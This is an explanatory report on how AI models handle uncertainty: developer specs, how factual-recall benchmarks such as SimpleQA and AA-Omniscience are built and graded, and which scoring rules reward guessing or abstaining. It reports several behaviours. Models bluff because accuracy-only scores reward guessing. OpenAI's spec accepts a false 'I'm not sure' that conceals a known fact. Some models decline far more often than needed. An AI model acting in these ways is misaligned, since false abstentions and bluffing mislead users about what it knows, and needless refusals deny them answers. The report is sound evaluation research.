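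OpenAI's ranking of outcomes can't settle whether the model should answer at all, because the model doesn't know in advance which outcome it will get. A model that is 70% sure needs a numerical score for each outcome to choose between a gamble and a safe middle result. The scores in the hedging example above fit the ranking and leave a wide range of confidence levels at which the model should hedge. If a hedged right answer instead scores 0.5, a hedged error −0.5 and a confident error −1, the scores still fit the ranking, but the model should answer plainly when it is more than 50% sure, abstain when it is less sure, and never hedge. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking "vague" for this reason.

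The current version of the Spec, dated 29 October 2026 according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arranges its guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, so some of the advice on wording may have gone. The approach has probably survived, since Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". Two months before the October update, OpenAI had clarified how models should treat false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

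Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from Claude, relies more on judgement. Claude should be calibrated in its uncertainty, admit when it doesn't know, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also treats an unhelpful reply as having real downsides, not as a safe choice. These principles give clearer guidance on how Claude should express a belief than on whether it should offer one. A model that is 60% sure of a dose could satisfy them by giving the figure with a warning or by declining to give one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't say how many answers it is worth withholding to avoid one error.

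The threshold does not apply to fiction, which OpenAI and Anthropic treat in much the same way. OpenAI lets the model make up official statistics for a satirical article, on the grounds that the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, which exclude brainstorming, persuasive writing and role play that the user has set up.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more over whether a model may falsely claim ignorance. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to hide the fact that it is based on GPT-4, and OpenAI accepts "I'm not sure" as the reply. Here the model conceals something it knows with words that look like an abstention. Anthropic allows Claude to keep quiet about which model powers a product, but not to deny being Claude. Users who learn that a model sometimes says "I'm not sure" to keep a secret have less reason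 to believe it when it really is unsure.

These documents are also not evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target. The section on scoring covers whether models follow an explicitly stated threshold.

### Would users put up with "I don't know"?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made the best-known commercial objection to models admitting uncertainty in The Conversation in 2025. He argued that people used to confident answers would probably soon abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. He pointed to an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with confident ones, even when the confident readings were wrong. He also argued that estimating uncertainty is expensive, because a model may have to produce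 and compare several answers, and a company that handles millions of questions a day pays for each answer.

Competition further discourages companies from letting their models say they don't know. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* asks why a company would adopt a change that draws attention to its product's flaws if its rivals don't. A user who gets "I don't know" from one app can ask another, which may well guess.

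OpenAI's product changes give the objection some support. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 after observing that users preferred faster replies. In March it released a version of GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer dead ends and caveats, in response to user feedback. The March update shows that users notice needless warnings and complain about them, but not that they prefer a wrong answer to an admission that the model doesn't know, because OpenAI reported that the update also made answers more accurate.

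The 30% figure, however, is far too high an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. Users seek information in only about a fifth of their messages. If the model abstained on 30% of those and on nothing else, users would see "I don't know" in about 6% of replies. Extending the same rate to practical guidance would raise that share to about 14%. The threshold for abstaining can also vary by use, so a model that never abstains from writing slogans can still abstain often on drug doses, where a user has more reason to value the warning. Xing accepted that the economics change in fields such as medicine and finance, where errors are expensive.

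The same reasoning weakens the objection about computation. Kalai and colleagues tested a check in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Generating two answers and comparing them may triple the computing cost of a reply. If a product ran the check on only the riskiest 10% of messages, its total computing cost would rise by about 20%.

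Kalai and colleagues also reply that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. Their example is a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when asked a question in that language. This is a good answer to the claim that only large models can avoid hallucinations, but it is a less convincing answer to Xing. Kalai and colleagues concede that a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be, and most hard questions involve this kind of partial knowledge.

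There is little direct evidence on which balance users prefer. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, expert reviewers preferred it to the faster o3 in every category the company tested, which suggests that some people will accept slower answers if they are more reliable. But those reviewers were judging the quality of answers and could recognise errors. Ordinary users often can't, so early satisfaction and return visits will be higher for a model that guesses. To measure how caution affects whether users stay, a developer could randomly assign them to confidence thresholds of 50% or 75%, check a sample of the answers and tell the affected users about any errors. Comparing how many people in each group still use the product some months later would then capture the effects of both lost trust in wrong answers and frustration with abstentions.

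## Build and grade a test of factual recall

To set a sensible threshold, a developer has to know how often the model is right when it answers from memory, which a test of closed-book questions can measure. It is hard to write thousands of questions that each have one undisputed answer, and to mark the replies consistently. The best-documented attempt is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Google researchers published a cleaned version, SimpleQA Verified, a year after SimpleQA's release.

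### Choose questions with one lasting answer

OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write questions that made clear what would count as an answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two correct answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the writers had to ask "which city" or "which company". For the same reason, they asked "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

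The answer also had to stay the same over time. For example, trainers could ask who Meredith's partner was in Season 13 of the television series Grey's Anatomy, but not who her current partner is, since that could change with any new season. Trainers had to link to a web page that supported the answer, and the question had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

Finally, the questions had to be hard. Trainers saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. This keeps a test useful for longer, but makes it better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often a model will be wrong in use. A model that scores 40% on it will not get 60% of its users' questions wrong. To estimate that error rate, the museum in the earlier example needs a random sample of its visitors' questions.

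Selecting hard questions also tends to pick out faulty ones. If the answer key is wrong, good models' answers won't match it, and the question will look hard. So developers should recheck the answer key after selecting the hard questions.

### Have other people answer the questions

A second trainer answered each SimpleQA question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second trainer agreed that the answer was unique and stable, and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

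A third trainer then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and matched the agreed answer on 94.4% of them. Wei and colleagues read the other 56 replies to find out what had gone wrong:

| Cause of the mismatch | Questions |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The third trainer answered only part of the question | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
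| The question or its agreed answer was faulty | 28 |

OpenAI used the 28 faults to estimate that about 3% of the test is faulty. One faulty question was about the distance between two cities but didn't specify whether to drive or fly. Another was about the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, for which two reputable websites gave different answers. A third was about when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015.

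With a sample of this size, the true fault rate could be from about 2% to 4%. The estimate is probably a little low, because three people who rely on the same incorrect page will agree on the wrong answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. Such mistakes can also spread to other tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors from older tests into newer ones whose developers had assumed the original answers were correct.

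### Remove duplicates and balance the topics

A test can have a correct answer to every question and still cover the wrong mix of subjects. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 SimpleQA questions, or 2.7% of the test, asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model trained on one table of those dates could gain almost three points without improving at anything else. The researchers blame the trainers' incentives, and they cut the test down in several steps:

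| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with very similar meanings | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with very similar wording | 2,664 |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 |
| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 1,218 |
| Drop questions whose sources conflict | 1,073 |
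| Drop questions that leading models all answer correctly | 1,000 |

To find questions with similar meanings, they used a model that turns each question into a list of numbers, so software can measure how similar two questions are. They then looked for shared words and reviewed the closest matches by hand. Balancing mattered because dates made up 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers, which penalised any model unusually bad at dates. Dates now make up 22%.

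The search for conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, which is about four times OpenAI's estimate of the fault rate. One reason is that the researchers applied a stricter standard, for example by dropping numerical questions if the sources disagreed with the key by more than 5%. Another likely reason is that, at several earlier steps, they had favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, which would be more likely to be faulty.

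The smaller test is also less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error from sampling is about 1.5 percentage points with 4,326 questions and 3.1 points with 1,000.

### Tell the grader what counts as correct

SimpleQA uses a language model to compare each reply with the answer key and grade it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. Under OpenAI's original instructions, a reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect, because contradicting the answer key counts as an error even when the reply is hedged. Refusals and replies of "I don't know" count as not attempted.

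Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each mark, and disagreed with the grader on two. The grader rejected 15 of the third trainer's about 959 correct answers, or 1.6%, which suggests a slightly higher error rate.

Chat models usually write longer replies than trainers do, which makes them harder to grade. To find the difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each reply ten times with increased randomness, then read the replies whose marks varied most. Many of these added extra information, gave an approximate number or claimed that the answer didn't exist. Under the new instructions, the grader judges only the part of a reply that answers the question. It marks a reply that lists several candidates as not attempted unless the reply settles on one.

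Haas and colleagues also set an acceptable range for many numerical answers. For example, the answer key lists 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019. The grader now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so it marks 8,333 as correct, where before it was incorrect. Small counts must still be exact. Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score (explained in the next section) from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

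Grading errors distort scores more when they all go in one direction. *LazyMem* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, used people to check model graders' marks on two tests. On the first, 34 of 1,300 marks were wrong, split almost evenly between too generous and too harsh. On the second, 294 of 3,768 were wrong, and 293 of those were correct answers marked incorrect, often because the reply expressed the answer in a different form from the key. Such a grader lowers every model's score, but it most affects models whose phrasing is least like the key's. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of marks by hand whenever they add a new model.

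### How a 3% fault rate affects close scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 30 of them faulty. Model A scores 96.0% and model B scores 94.5%, so A is ahead by 15 questions. But A may have learned from the same mistaken web pages as the people who wrote the key. If A matched the key on 25 of the faulty questions and B on only 5, the result on the other 970 questions looks different:

| | Model A | Model B |
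|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 960 | 945 |
| Faulty questions that matched the key | 25 | 5 |
| Sound questions answered correctly | 935 | 940 |

B is more accurate, although A scores higher. In the worst case, faulty questions can shift the gap between two models by the whole fault rate, which is 3 points here. The shift is usually smaller. If each model independently matched the key on a random half of the faulty questions, the typical shift would be about 0.4 points.

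A gap of 1.5 points would be weak evidence even without any faults, because its 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points if we treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question can reduce this margin, but it can't correct the faulty answers.

Very high scores on such a test are also suspicious. A model that scores 99% has at most 10 answers marked wrong, so it must have matched the key on at least 20 of the 30 faulty questions. A truthful model may match some of these by chance, for example by choosing 2014 for Lennon's car when the key also says 2014. But a model that matches many more than chance would explain has probably learned the key's mistakes.

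The 3% estimate applies to the original SimpleQA, and the cleaned version should contain fewer faults. But the same calculation works for any test whose developer has estimated a fault rate.

### The prompt can change the ranking

Models differ greatly in how often they answer when they are unsure. In the first SimpleQA Verified results, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of the whole test right, while GPT-4.1 attempted 99.3% and got 39.8% right. Opus 4 would have matched GPT-4.1's score if it had guessed on every question it skipped and got 32% of them right. The scores can't show whether it would have, so they don't establish that GPT-4.1 could recall twice as many of the facts.

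Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, changed its prompt to deal with this problem. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, since 27 August 2026 each question has come with an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." The instruction tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for its single best guess. Epoch chose this wording after trying nine instructions, as well as the bare question, on 12 models.

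When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new instruction cut the average rate among the models Epoch retested from 15% to under 1%. Epoch retired all its earlier scores because a higher score under the new prompt might only mean that the model had guessed more.

The instruction sets the penalty for an error in the earlier formula to zero, so the model should always guess. This makes the test a better measure of recall, but it no longer shows whether the model abstains when it should. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates model size from factual recall, runs into the same problem and treats its estimates for models trained heavily to decline as lower bounds. A developer choosing a model for a product should run both versions, since users rarely invite a model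 to guess.

Reasoning level and access to search also affect scores. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* page reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro model gets 45.0% on SimpleQA Verified without extended reasoning, 46.2% at the high setting and 57.9% at the maximum. Search has to be off, because Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score almost 100%.

### Has the model seen the answers?

SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, so they can end up in a model's training text. This contamination can raise a model's score without making the model better at answering other questions. Epoch suspects that it happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. In April 2026, Qwen3 Max ranked third, behind two Gemini models, in a table of 36 models' scores on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Its score was 67.5%.

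A high score alone doesn't prove contamination. A stronger check is to write new questions about equally obscure facts and see whether the suspect model's score falls much more than other models' scores. If a model also repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers, and those answers are hard to find elsewhere, its training data probably included the key.

Finding a test's questions online is weaker evidence. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of 12 multiple-choice tests, found that 47% of the TruthfulQA questions it sampled were on the web. In its analysis, removing contaminated questions didn't change the ranking of models, but removing badly written ones did. A leak that helps every model equally makes them all look more knowledgeable than they are without changing their ranking.

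### Does SimpleQA Verified still separate the leading models?

Scores have risen quickly. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% on SimpleQA Verified and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 72.1%. In April 2026, DeepSeek compared six models in its documentation for V4-Pro. The table also shows their scores on Chinese SimpleQA, taken from AlphaNeural's copy of that documentation.

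| Model | SimpleQA Verified | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.9% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.1% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9% | 75.9% |

Gemini led the English test by almost 18 points, far more than a 3% fault rate could explain, although some of its lead may have come from a greater willingness to guess. The gap of 0.9 points between Claude and GPT-5.4 is too small to rank them. These scores predate Epoch's new prompt and the current generation of models, so they don't show how far apart today's leaders are. The test will stop being useful for comparing them once several score above about 95%.

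### FACTS keeps half its questions private

Google's FACTS suite includes a newer closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, alongside tests of search, grounding and questions about images. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions, half public and half private (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts data science competitions, holds the private half and tests the models. Keeping half the questions private makes contamination less likely. It also makes contamination easier to spot, because a model that had learned the public answers would do noticeably better on the public half.

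The questions come from topics that many users have shown interest in, and some read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown". The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro find answers with web search and kept the answers that Wikipedia supported. They kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. None of those five was on the leaderboard, so the selection didn't directly penalise any model being compared.

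At this stage, a question could have remained simply because Gemini's own answer was wrong. Three people therefore checked every question and answer, correcting some and discarding others. The stability rule may still have let through some doubtful cases, such as a question about the boxer Cristian Mijares's record, which would change if he fought again.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the replies, marking each one three times, and the researchers average the results. They added a fourth mark, "unknown", for when the grader can't determine whether a reply matches the key. A panel of graders from Google, OpenAI and xAI produced the same ranking, which is some reassurance that Gemini's grading isn't biased towards its own model family.

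Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on this test, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%, each with a margin of error of about two points. As on SimpleQA with the bare question, part of the difference comes from how often models decline to answer. Opus 4.5 declined 14.0% of questions and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4%. But even if Opus had correctly answered every question it declined, it would still have been more than 30 points behind Gemini.

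### What short questions leave out

The rules that make these tests easy to grade also exclude much of what people ask. FACTS discards questions on which reliable sources disagree, so a model could score very well without having to explain a historical controversy fairly. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench* covers some of the excluded kinds of questions with 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises and outdated information.

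Recent events are missing too, because SimpleQA's questions had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

A score in English is also a poor guide to accuracy in other languages. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) introduced a separate set of questions in Chinese. In DeepSeek's results, Gemini's lead over V4-Pro falls from 17.7 points on SimpleQA Verified to 1.5 on the Chinese test. The two tests contain different questions, so language may not be the only reason. A product for Chinese users still needs its own test, preferably with questions written in Chinese rather than translated from English.

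A test that asks each question once, in one form, can miss inconsistent answers. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam repeats simple questions and varies them slightly (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). Models can also get a fact right on its own but wrong in a longer reply. A model might give Einstein's correct birth date when asked for it, but a different one in an account of his life. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found this pattern across 16 models.

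Advice is the largest omission from a test of factual recall. People ask ChatGPT for practical guidance more often than for information, and requests for guidance seldom have a single correct answer.

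## Choose a scoring rule that counts wrong answers and abstentions

A model's replies on a test of factual recall are right answers, wrong answers or abstentions. The developer has to combine the counts of each into a score, and the formula can determine which model ranks higher.

### Seven scores from the same replies

Two small OpenAI models from 2025 serve as an example here, though newer models have replaced both. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. In the table, A is the share of all questions a model gets right and E is the share it gets wrong.

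| Score | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | E | 26% | 75% |
| Coverage | A + E | 48% | 99% |
| Correct given attempted | A / (A + E) | 45.8% | 24.2% |
| F1 | 2A / (1 + A + E) | 29.7% | 24.1% |
| Net score | A − E | −4 | −51 |
| Conditional hallucination rate | E / (1 − A) | 33.3% | 98.7% |

o4-mini is more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but a small penalty for wrong answers reverses their ranking. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. These scores are equal when L is 2/49, or about 0.04. So gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better model for anyone who thinks 24 wrong answers do at least as much harm as one right answer does good.

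The other scores also have weaknesses. A model can get 100% for "correct given attempted" by answering only one question that it is sure about. SimpleQA uses F1 as a summary score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and "correct given attempted", so it is low if either of them is low. But F1 still rewards a lot of guessing, because an extra attempt raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 29.7%, gpt-5-thinking-mini would gain from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right. This threshold rises towards 50% as a model improves, so it depends on how much the model knows and not on how much harm an error does.

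The net score sets L at 1, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues credit the name to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety). They consider a 50% threshold wrong for many uses but better than the usual 0%. A developer who has worked out a different L for a product can use A − L × E.

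### Why guessing wins under plain accuracy

Plain accuracy sets L at 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed on the 52 questions in every 100 that it left unanswered, and had got a tenth of them right. Its accuracy would have risen from 22% to 27.2%, and its error rate from 26% to 72.8%. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would then have ranked it above o4-mini.

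Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, a guess may score higher. WildBench has a model mark replies to real users' messages out of 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. SWE-bench, a programming test, scores a faulty fix the same as an admission that the model couldn't find a fix. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option.

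This is why Kalai and colleagues doubt that more tests of hallucination will help much. Developers choose training data and methods partly by their effect on the headline scores, and many tests that don't penalise errors easily outweigh one that does. Kalai and colleagues explain why developers have a reason to tolerate guessing, but they don't measure how much of today's guessing comes from these scores.

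### AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a closed-book test that uses the net score as its headline figure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which were drawn from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

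Only three models scored above zero at launch, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than most models but scored below Claude Opus 4.1 because they guessed too often. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so a hospital and a law firm might reasonably have picked different models.

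By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43. With 6,000 questions, the sampling margin of error is about two points, so the two models are effectively tied.

Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, corrected faulty or ambiguous ones and wrote some new ones. The model GPT-5.6 Luna marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Partial answers count neither for nor against a model in the net score. The new set also has a public part, and the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page reports that the net scores of 86 models on the public and private parts differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there was little sign that the models had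 learned the published answers.

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in the newest results, with a net score of 67 and 79% accuracy at its highest reasoning setting. Its next two settings down score 65 and 64. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1, so easier questions probably do not explain Fable's rise from 43 to 67.

These scores depend on the product configuration as well as the model. Anthropic sends some of the messages flagged by its safety filters to a different Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested Claude Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

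### Why the "hallucination rate" misleads on its own

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the conditional hallucination rate defined above, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the test, at 1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. A buyer who compared models only by this rate would choose MiniCPM5-1B.

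The other columns of the table show why that would be a mistake. Fable 5 answered 65.4% of the questions correctly. It was wrong on 63.6% of the remaining 34.6%, or 22.0% of all questions. Subtracting 22.0 from 65.4 gives a net score of 43.4. The tiny model's 5% accuracy is an assumption made only to complete the calculation.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | "Hallucination rate" | Net score |
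|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that always replies "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Tiny model, if 5% right | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, but it is easy to misread as the share of all replies that are false. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news report, defined it as errors divided by all answers, yet gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which would add up to 142%. Under the correct definition, Gemini was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46% of questions, or about 40% of the total.

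The rate can also go up when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, its rate becomes 10/20, or 50%, even though it makes no more mistakes. Replacing an abstention with any answer, right or wrong, can never lower the rate.

Something similar happened in Fable 5's published results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a "hallucination rate" of 55% and a net score of 40 at launch, which together imply that the model was right on about 61% of the questions and wrong on 21%. By September, its accuracy was 65.4% and its error rate 22.0%, so its net score had improved by three points while its "hallucination rate" had worsened by almost nine. Artificial Analysis does not explain the change, but a new grader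 is a likely cause. In August, it replaced the model that marks AA-Omniscience and noted that scores rose slightly as a result (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Artificial Analysis also uses the hallucination rate in its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points, and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate) contributes up to 5. A program that always replies "I don't know" would get all 5 of those points, and a strong model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Based on its rounded figures, Fable 5.2 earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its non-hallucination rate. If it correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of abstaining, it would earn 8.0 and 2.0, a slightly lower total. Weighting accuracy and the net score instead would avoid this.

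The rate is still useful alongside accuracy. If two models have similar accuracy, the one with the lower rate more often abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. Two Gemini 4 models have rates of only 4% on version 1.1, far below Fable 5.2's. Neither is among the top three for net score, so each answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly. A model at that limit would answer just 1.4% of the questions wrong, and would overtake Fable 5.2 if each error cancelled out more than about 1.2 correct answers. That might well make it the better choice for a product that gives medical information.

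A single net score can hide such differences too. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5, and its accuracy and error rate both rose by 1.8 points, which left the net score almost unchanged. Anthropic describes this pattern in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026). Whether the change was an improvement depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 scores higher with no penalty (67.2 against 65.4) but lower with a penalty of 3 (−4.2 against −0.6).

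### State the scoring rule in the question

A model can't adjust to a penalty that only the evaluator knows about. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which shows the model how its answers will be scored. Each question comes with an instruction such as "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", along with the credit for abstaining. For ordinary accuracy, the instruction is to always give a best guess. Developers could add these instructions to the tests they already use, so the main leaderboards would no longer reward bluffing.

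They tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to see whether a developer who looked at the scores would adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was the two-answer check described earlier, in which the model abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then the score with it, in percentage points.

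| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check removed many errors (Gemini's error rate fell from 28% to 9%), but it also reduced every model's accuracy, as the first column shows, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check helped all four models at every penalty.

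Two details weaken that result a little. The check also raised the net score in the second column, where the models weren't told about the penalty, so subtracting errors is enough to make the check worthwhile. And the gain in the "told to guess" column comes from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers because abstaining is pointless there. Stating the rule adds a fair measure of both knowledge and caution. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so the plain question had understated what it could recall.

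Another run by the same researchers illustrates this point with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. (Its setup differed from the one behind the 22% and 24% at the start of this section, so the numbers differ too.) On plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini could answer slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, but its abstentions had hidden this. Those abstentions were still mostly justified, because fewer than a tenth of its additional guesses were correct.

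Kalai and colleagues then raised the stated penalty to 3 and to 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) quotes average scores per question ranging from −0.05 (Gemini 3 Pro) to −0.31 (GPT-5) at a penalty of 3, and from −1.01 (Claude Opus 4.5) to −1.50 (Gemini 3 Pro) at a penalty of 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

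### A model can abstain more without following the threshold

An evaluator may assume that a model is following a scoring rule if it abstains more often after reading the rule. Moon tested this assumption in November 2026. The main experiments used 12 versions of four open models, taken from successive stages of post-training. Each model had 3 to 8 billion weights. The questions were short and factual, and came from two public sets, TriviaQA and PopQA.

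For some questions, Moon added an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of abstentions across the 12 versions.

| | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention too, but it fell by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. The mention of abstaining changed the models' behavior, while the number had little effect. Small changes in wording also had larger effects than the threshold. Two paraphrases of the same 75% rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

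Moon argues that an evaluation with a stated rule should report three things, including how often the model abstains. This rate shows only that the model treats abstaining as a possible reply.

A model's decisions should also respond consistently to the threshold. If it declines a question at 50%, it should not answer the same question at 90%. One version of OLMo 3 failed this kind of test on up to 40% of the questions, although the average across versions was 13.5%. Moon also showed the model its own answer, stated that the answer had, say, a 70% chance of being correct, and asked whether to give it. A model that follows the rule would give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037.

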